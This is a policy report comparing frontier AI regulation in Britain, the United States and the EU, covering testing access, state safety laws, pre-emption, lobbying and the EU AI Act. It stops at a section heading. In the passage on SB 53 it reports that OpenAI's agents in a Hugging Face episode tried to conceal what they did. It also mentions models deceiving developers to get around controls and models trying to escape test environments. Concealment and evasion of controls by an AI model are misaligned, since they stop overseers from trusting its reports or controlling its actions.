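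The committee also pointed out that when AISI and a company disagree about a test result, the company currently decides. A power to restrict or halt deployment would give that decision to somebody accountable to Parliament. Like the kill switch, this power would have limited reach, because an order could stop a company from serving British users while the model remained available elsewhere. It could still help considerably against a danger that came mainly from people in Britain, such as fraud against British customers, but it would do little against foreign hackers.

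The problem is most severe with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The committee called for stronger safeguards before an irreversible release, and noted that Chinese developers were producing more and more open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. Britain could perhaps stop its hospitals from using a dangerous open-weight model, but it could not stop a company in China from publishing one.

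The other gaps were in independent verification of companies' safety claims, liability and redress for people harmed by AI, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection is especially important because employees may be the only people outside a company's management who know that an internal test went wrong.

The committee did not think one law could close all ten gaps. It suggested that Britain might need to combine five approaches: targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and proposed laws would fit together.

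The duty to prevent harm is probably the most useful of the five. It resembles the duty that the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 places on employers, and like other general duties it would not quickly become outdated. But somebody would have to decide afterwards whether a developer had taken adequate precautions, in a field with few agreed standards. Criminal penalties for misuse would add less, because hacking and preparing a biological attack are already crimes, and a further offence would not make a developer improve its safeguards.

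The report's title reflects its economic argument. Citing estimates by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, the committee wrote that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. It put the gain at "up to" £38 billion in extra output a year and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both amounts are for the top of the range, and at the bottom the annual gain would be about £12 billion. The committee reasoned that Britain will get these benefits only if people trust AI, and that people will trust it only if somebody is managing the risks. This is plausible, but the OECD estimated what AI might contribute, not how much of that depends on regulation.

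Governments normally reply to committee reports within two months, so a formal answer was not due until January 2027. Well before then, the business secretary indicated fairly clearly what the answer would be.

### Reynolds's argument about access

Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it passed an AI law. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that he thought a legal duty to submit models for independent testing before release would be counter-productive, and that no country could pass such a law alone. He described much of the AI race as a contest between the United States and China. He thought having rules but no companies to apply them to was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

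Only seven weeks earlier, ministers had tabled a clause that, on Smith's reading, would let them test foreign models. The clause is consistent with Reynolds's position if it is meant for essential services and incidents, and Reynolds was objecting to a general duty that applies before release. But that distinction might not do much to reassure a company that would leave Britain over a testing law.

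Reynolds worried that British people and businesses would lose access to products. Constantin reports that the Guardian found officials had a separate worry, that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain created a new regulator. Companies may well share less with a body that can punish them. That is a good reason to keep AISI's research separate from enforcement, but a weaker reason to have no regulator at all. Britain has a similar separation in aviation, where one body investigates accidents and another regulates airlines.

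Britain already relies on these models for its own defence. In his October statement, Narayan reported that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in software belonging to 18 participating departments. Smith gives another example from that month, when OpenAI's tools helped to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is used by 70% of websites. A testing rule could make the country less safe for a time if British defenders had to wait for a new model that attackers abroad could already use. This is the most serious drawback of a delay, and a law could reduce it by letting approved security teams use a model before the general public.

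In September the White House reportedly asked that American agencies see new models before AISI did. This supports Reynolds in one respect, because it suggests that Washington is prepared to influence who sees a model and when. But Britain had no testing law at the time, so avoiding legislation and staying on good terms with the companies had not secured AISI's access. Narayan said ministers then spent several weeks working with the developers and the American government to keep that access, and that AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

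Whether a company would withdraw also depends on what the law requires. Reporting incidents or handing over existing test results is a small burden, and it would be strange for a developer to give up the British market to avoid it. Providing a model for testing would be a larger one, though the leading developers had often done this voluntarily since late 2024. A rule that no model may launch until a British official approves it could disrupt a worldwide release, and a company might reasonably launch elsewhere first. Reynolds's argument is strong against such a rule but much weaker against the other requirements.

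Some companies now say they want compulsory testing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, argues that the law should require governments to test the most advanced models before release. It also calls on governments to set safety standards and invest in the staff and secure facilities that testing needs. Microsoft wants countries to align their tests, so it might still object if Britain invented its own. But its position makes it harder to claim that any testing law would drive the industry away.

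### What the figures on delayed releases show

Smith argues that regulation is already delaying British access to frontier models. She cites the research group GovAI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States.

A difference in release dates can have causes other than regulation. Britain has never had a testing law for frontier models, so such a law cannot explain the 7%, though data protection or online safety rules might explain some of it. Other delays could have been commercial, since a company with limited computing capacity may prefer to serve its home market first. An American order such as the export restrictions of June 2026 would also keep a model out of Britain, without any action by British regulators.

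The comparison with the EU is more informative because the EU has a law on general-purpose models and Britain does not. If European regulation explained the whole difference, it would account for four releases in every hundred. This is a rough estimate, as the EU also differs from Britain in its competition rules and in how many languages a product may need to support. Despite the EU's rules, companies neither delayed nor withheld the other 89% of releases there.

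Nor does a percentage of releases reveal how long people had to wait. A model that arrives a week late counts the same as one that never arrives, and a minor update counts the same as a flagship. For Reynolds's argument the distinction is crucial. The best models have been gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a delay of 30 days would leave British users a little over one point behind:

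14 × 30/365 ≈ 1.2 points

If companies stopped releasing new models in Britain, the gap would grow to about 14 points after a year. A short delay would be a nuisance for most businesses and a real problem for cyber defenders, while a permanent loss of access would seriously damage the economy. The GovAI figures that Smith cites do not show which of these a British law would risk, and they are weak evidence that it would risk a permanent loss.

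Researchers could better test the regulatory explanation by examining the reasons for each delay, comparing Britain with countries that have similar markets but lighter rules, and checking whether delays increased when a particular law took effect. Without such evidence, the 7% figure is best read as a sign that companies can treat Britain differently from the United States, whether or not Parliament legislates.

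### Byrne's reply

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, and that several countries could act together. Governments already set terms for other imported products. A foreign carmaker has to meet British safety standards to sell cars in Britain, even though Britain does not run its factories.

The comparison works well for models that companies sell to the British public or to British firms. Companies want that revenue, and complying with a modest rule would usually cost them less than leaving. The comparison works less well for models that a developer keeps for its own use or offers only to Americans, because Parliament would have no British sale to attach a condition to. It also works poorly for open-weight models, which users can download without buying anything.

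Britain also has more to regulate than Reynolds suggested. Smith is right that it has no independent developer of leading general-purpose models, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Parliament can make rules for its work there even though its parent company is American. Parliament would have to be careful, because researchers and computing work can move abroad more easily than a car factory.

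Acting with other countries would improve Britain's bargaining position, since a company would lose more by leaving several markets than one. Even with different laws, the countries could accept each other's test results, so that a developer went through one demanding examination instead of five. That would meet Microsoft's concern about alignment and reduce the delay for users. But the allies would still depend on American companies, and Washington could put pressure on each of them separately.

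Byrne has the better case on a law that starts with incident reports and a right to see test results. Britain could pass one without putting much access at risk, and would see how the companies responded before attempting anything stronger. Reynolds's warning is a strong argument against acting alone on a power to block releases, and Britain would be wise to find partners first. But he treats these two kinds of law as if they were the same when he says that no single country could pass a testing law.

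### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Burnham's preferred route is an international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. On 30 November Burnham said he would use it to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, built on four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
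- Governments and the public know about the risks, because developers are open about them and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in science and medicine for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would use it to do harm.

The guardrails cover some of the same ground as the committee's ten gaps. A government could write quick reporting and independent checks into law fairly soon. The first guardrail is closer to a research goal, because AISI's directors had just warned Burnham that current safety techniques might not be adequate for much more capable systems. The fourth is too general for anyone to tell whether a country had complied. None of them specifies who could stop a release if the independent experts found a serious problem.

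AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. This could be the most useful part of the plan. If governments agreed how to test for a dangerous capability and what result should cause concern, each would find it easier to legislate, and companies would face fewer conflicting demands.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Budget had set aside another £500 million for work that included testing frontier AI and improving cyber defences. For the time being, however, he was asking the companies to be open and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, and they could decline both.

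Senior figures in the government broadly agreed about the danger. In early December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm. AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. But ministers would not accept a British duty to submit to such testing, and the Compact offered them a way to pursue the same aim without Britain being the only country to impose such a duty.

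The G20 has the right members for this, because nearly all frontier developers are based in the United States or China. But it works by consensus, so either country could block a text, which makes it difficult to agree on anything demanding. Its declarations are also not legally binding. The United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in Johannesburg. The American administration reportedly wants to examine new models before Britain does, so it would have little reason to welcome foreign inspectors.

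The Commons committee wants to go further than a declaration and has asked for evidence on how Britain could use the same presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. A convention is usually a treaty, which binds the countries that ratify it, and many countries then need domestic legislation to carry it out. Britain would need its own law before it could require a developer to give independent experts access.

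## The United States: executive orders, state laws and Congress

Unlike Britain, the United States has legal authority over most of the world's leading AI developers, but Congress has never passed a law on the safety of frontier models. President Joe Biden imposed a reporting duty by executive order in 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. California and New York then passed their own laws, which the Trump administration has tried to override. In 2026 the administration began to influence when companies could release their best models, although its own executive order disclaimed any power to license them.

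### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and can bind private companies only if an existing statute gives the president that power. Biden's officials relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law for directing industry for national defence. The act lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. Wilful refusal is a crime, but the maximum fine is only $10,000.

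The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies had to describe the training, report who held the model's parameters and how they were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, because even a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a pathogen.

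Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. The order drew that line at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, which in 2023 meant about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold for a reportable model in:

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

Real training runs achieve perhaps 40% of a cluster's theoretical speed, so a month is a more realistic training time. Officials could therefore hear about a cluster before anyone had used it to train a reportable model. But they gained no power to stop a company from training or releasing such a model, whatever the reports contained.

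Opponents argued that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for shortages and emergencies, not for routine supervision of commercial software. No court settled the question. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

The order also gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, many due within a year. Some of the hardest went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory inside the Commerce Department. NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance on generative AI, secure software development and red-teaming. It was also setting up the US AI Safety Institute, which the government announced the week of the Bletchley summit.

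NIST had little money for this work. The Washington Post reported in March 2024 that NIST staff were dealing with leaking roofs, mould and power cuts. That month Congress cut the agency's budget by about a tenth and set aside up to $10 million for the new institute, a small fraction of the £100 million that Britain had given its taskforce. NIST still published its main guidance on time, though some of it only in draft. These shortages made the order harder to carry out, but it remained in force until a new president ended it.

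### What the revocation removed

On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148. This ended the reporting duty and the unfinished rule on quarterly reports. The federal government no longer had a standing right to know that a company was training a very large model. Biden had created the duty without Congress, so his successor could undo it by executive order.

Much of the rest survived. Agencies had already finished many of their tasks, and NIST's guidance remained available. The safety institute continued because it was part of NIST and its testing depended on agreements with companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as giving NIST access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover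 every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its technical work but concentrated on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also began evaluating foreign models, especially Chinese ones.

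### Who tests models now

CAISI still tests models only with their developers' consent, as AISI does in Britain. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements gave it access to models from most of the leading American developers.

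CAISI's position inside the government was much weaker. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including $5 million from a loan. AISI had almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI but none found by CAISI.

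CAISI also lost two leaders in four months. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director was then the centre's acting head, according to Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, questioned reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI did not stop entirely. In July, it and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

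Trump gave the leading role to intelligence and security officials instead. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

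The main weakness of a compute threshold is that increasingly capable models fall below it as training methods improve. A threshold based on capability avoids this problem, but this one measures only cyber ability. A model that was poor at hacking and unusually good at biology could fall outside it, and outsiders cannot tell where the line is because the test is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres as independent assessors. That would add some delay, but these centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they do not depend on the developers for money.

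The administration finished the details of the scheme in August but shared them only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September. The NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

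No statute requires developers to submit to these tests. The order states that it should not be read as creating a compulsory licence, and the legal publication Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have created one without existing statutory authority or a new act. However, the administration did have binding power over exports, and it used that power to impose the restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. Americans lost access along with foreigners, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

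Other companies were affected too. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview two weeks later, and the administration approved a broad launch twelve days after that. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only, because developers have seen what can happen to a company that falls out with the government. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that often criticises Trump, but OpenAI's statements support its account of the facts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restricted launch "bad news" and attributed it to the government's request.

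The United States could therefore stop a release, at least for a time. But officials decided case by case, with no published standard and no clear right of appeal. According to Transformer, the decision about Mythos and Fable came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and cabinet members, and CAISI's evaluations had little influence on it.

### California and New York

State legislators had started work on their own rules before Biden's order was revoked. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which went much further than the federal reporting duty. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of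 "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic asked for changes and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and criminal penalties for lying to it. He also limited the attorney general's power to sue before anyone had suffered harm. Both houses passed the amended bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom argued that a law based on the size of a model could give the public false reassurance, because a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

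His first objection is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. The important difference between the bills is in what they require of developers. Wiener had rebuilt the bill around disclosure, following the advice of an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. The new law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report dangers. It does not require developers to hold back a dangerous model, and it has no shutdown requirement. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement before the final vote.

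New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

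| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those training models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Those with models above 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model |
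| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $1 million |

The fines are small for companies of this size. One million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer with the full duties. Under SB 1047, a developer that had spent $100 million on computing could have been fined $10 million if its violation had caused harm. Unlike California, New York also created an office in its financial regulator to oversee frontier developers.

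SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly, as the case of OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face suggests. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Since the agents had tried to conceal what they did, OpenAI might have had to report the episode on that ground, though its lawyers could have argued the opposite.

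Even so, these laws impose legal requirements that Britain does not have. California officials have a legal right to certain incident reports, and a developer that publishes a safety framework must follow it. Illinois legislators passed their own frontier safety bill in spring 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The governors of California and New York signed legislation only once it no longer restricted what developers could release.

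### The fight over pre-emption

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a federal law, with or without national safety rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate tied the ban to federal broadband funding, and supporters briefly considered shortening it to five years. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

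That margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and defeat was certain. But many Republicans did object, including governors who wanted to keep their states' laws on child safety and deepfakes. Another attempt to pass the ban, through the annual defence bill, failed in late 2025.

Trump then tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. The order directed other agencies to examine whether their own rules could override state law.

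An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has made this argument against each federal move since December 2025. The administration needs a court to rule that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law. That law concerns algorithmic discrimination, so winning that case would not by itself remove SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

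In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that offered federal duties for frontier developers in exchange for a three-year pause on state rules for model development. Frontier developers would have had to use a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also have authorised $100 million for CAISI.

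Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the bipartisan draft bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan's office said the draft would pre-empt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Transformer judged that the draft had almost no chance of passing because most Democrats would not accept such broad pre-emption.

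Obernolte and Trahan returned with the FRONTIER Act, which pre-empts less state law and requires independent assessments. According to a press release from Obernolte's office, the bill covers companies based on how much they invest in AI research and development. That should work better than a fixed compute threshold as training becomes cheaper, though it could miss a developer that builds a strong model on a small budget. In reactions collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. AVERI has an obvious interest in auditing, but Purser had criticised the first draft.

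A smaller bill, Obernolte's proposal to put CAISI into law, went further in the House, where the Science Committee advanced it on 25 June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre, but the bill would not require a company to give the centre a model. Transformer reports that House procedure limited the authorised funding to $20 million.

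As of early December 2026, Congress had neither pre-empted state AI laws nor enacted a federal safety standard. Any bill it does not pass by early January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard has become more likely.

### Industry influence

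AI companies have lobbied to shape these decisions. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counted 648 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI's spending on lobbying rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million over the same period. These sums are small for a large company, and the figures don't cover what the organisations asked for or whether they got it.

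Election spending is larger. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as it does not coordinate with a candidate. The group favours a national framework over separate state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such spending may discourage politicians from sponsoring safety bills, even those who win their races.

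AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic may benefit from rules it already follows, but its donation shows that "the industry" is too broad a category to explain why a particular proposal failed.

Money is also only part of how companies influence policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues studied the other channels in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators or legislators to put its interests ahead of the public's. The researchers asked which outcomes would count as capture in the United States, which companies were exerting influence, and how they did it. They then counted how many interviews mentioned each channel:

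| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as through research funding | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Capture of the media | 7 |

The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Several of the channels of capture depend on companies knowing more than officials. An official who cannot judge a technical claim may rely on the company that made it, or on an academic whose work the company funds.

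The study is good evidence of what informed people thought was happening, but much weaker evidence of how much difference it made, because it interviewed only 17 experts, who were not chosen at random. An expert who names lobbying as a channel has not shown that it changed a vote. The state laws give more direct evidence, because large developers objected to duties on release and those duties disappeared from the laws that governors signed. But governors had their own reasons to avoid a quarrel with a large local employer, and the 99 to 1 vote went against companies that wanted pre-emption.

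### The case against state rules and early mandates

There is a reasonable argument for a single national standard. A company sells the same model in California as in Ohio, so one large state can in effect make policy for the whole country. States can also define the same term differently. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, found disagreement about key definitions and scope, and warned that such details have often held up legislation. A company with three lawyers will find several sets of reporting rules much harder to manage than Google will. State officials also rarely see classified intelligence about how foreign governments might use a model.

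Only a few states have passed frontier safety laws, and New York amended its law to resemble California's. Both laws reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The complaint about fifty sets of rules applies more to AI law in general, since 38 states adopted about 100 measures in 2025 on subjects from chatbots to deepfakes. A narrow form of federal pre-emption could override conflicting duties on frontier developers and leave other state AI laws in place.

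The national security argument against regulation is that it causes delay. The intelligence firm RANE warned in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own. Trump shared some of this concern. According to Just Security, he withdrew a draft of his testing order in May 2026, hours before the planned signing, and the version he later signed cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

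Khanna's letter cites estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind the leading American ones. A 30-day delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead, while the original 90 days could have used up half or all of it. These figures are the worst case, because they assume that a developer stops improving its models while it waits. In practice it can continue its research and use the new model internally, so a delay reduces its sales and user numbers more than it slows its technical progress. The lost sales and users could still matter abroad, where a customer who adopts a Chinese open-weight model may not switch back.

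Testing also carries risks. The Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers. And if a law specified today's tests, companies might have to keep passing them after researchers had found better ones. Both risks are good reasons for strong security and for letting an agency choose the tests, but neither applies to a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident.

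### Consumer law and the power to halt

With no federal AI safety statute, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has turned to a 1914 law. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News) reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios) reported that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

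The FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company said or left out something in a way likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. A developer that advertised safeguards its own tests had shown to be weak could face a deception claim. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

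This lets the federal government compel answers, which CAISI cannot do. The FTC can subpoena internal records that a company would never volunteer, and it can go to court if the company refuses. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Settlements in such cases often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, so the FTC could end up supervising a developer's safety work without any AI law.

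Consumer law is still poorly suited to frontier AI risk. It applies most clearly to what a company tells its customers, and a danger that arises in an internal test may not involve any customers. The unfairness test could cover more, but the FTC would have to show that substantial injury to consumers was likely, which is difficult to prove for a catastrophe that has never happened. Enforcing the rules against deception could also discourage disclosure. Detailed safety promises give the agency more statements to challenge, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to say as little as possible. SB 53 partly corrects this by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

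Other proposals would give the government the power to stop a model directly. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day. In 2026, members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress objects to how Trump used export controls, but thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to attach conditions, including public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overturn the president's decision.

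A power to halt the release of frontier AI would need a new statute. The Supreme Court expects Congress to authorize an agency clearly before the agency claims authority over a question of great economic and political importance, and licensing frontier AI would almost certainly qualify. Developers might also argue that a ban on release violates the First Amendment, since computer code can count as speech. Courts have allowed some prior approval systems where the law sets clear standards and gives the applicant a prompt hearing. A published test and a quick appeal would therefore make a halt power fairer and more likely to survive in court.

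Compulsory testing now has support in both parties. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to set federal safety standards and require independent tests, including for models that try to escape their test environment (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). That month Trump gave responsibility for AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its findings are due in early February 2027, about a month after the new Congress convenes. Trump can veto any bill that Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

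## The European Union's AI Act and the difficulty of carrying it out

The European Union passed a full AI statute in 2024. It puts legal duties on the developers of frontier models, and since August 2026 an office in Brussels has been able to fine those who ignore them. By early December that office had sent dozens of letters but opened no formal cases. The rules for AI in recruitment, education and lending, which were central to the original draft, will not apply until December 2027.

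### A draft built around intended use

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. It treated AI much as the EU treats lifts or toys: a manufacturer states what its product is for, and the law sets requirements to match. The draft had four levels of risk:

- It banned a few practices outright, such as social scoring by public authorities.
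- High-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, would have to meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and accuracy.
- Chatbots and deepfakes would need a label.
- Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, would face no new duties.

The draft's list of high-risk uses suits software with one job. A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants knows what customers will do with it, and can check whether it treats women fairly. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the draft, and the model behind it could rank applicants, explain a diagnosis or write malware, though OpenAI had not chosen any one of these as its purpose. If the law counted such a model as high-risk because somebody might use it that way, the developer would have to prepare for every high-risk use. If it did not, a small firm that built a recruitment tool on the model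 would be solely responsible for complying, even though it could not inspect the model's training data. Some of the worst dangers, such as help with a pathogen, were not covered by any use on the list.

National governments had noticed part of the problem before ChatGPT. Their joint position of December 2022 would have let the Commission extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems later. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and proposed duties for the developers of "foundation models".

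### France, Germany and Italy object

By autumn 2023, negotiators were close to agreeing on light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed the plan. In a joint paper, they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, with no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

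British ministers had made a similar argument that year, but France and Germany also had companies to protect. Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were trying to catch up with American developers, and a former French digital minister, Cédric O, was advising Mistral and campaigning against strict rules. Industrial policy seems to have mattered more than doubts about the technology, because the three governments had agreed in principle to rules for general-purpose AI a year earlier.

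Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the model rules, and the two sides reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. The duties stayed binding, but the act describes them only briefly and leaves the detail to a code of practice that developers would help write, so the three governments got part of what they had asked for. The act came into force on 1 August 2024.

### How the 10²⁵ presumption works

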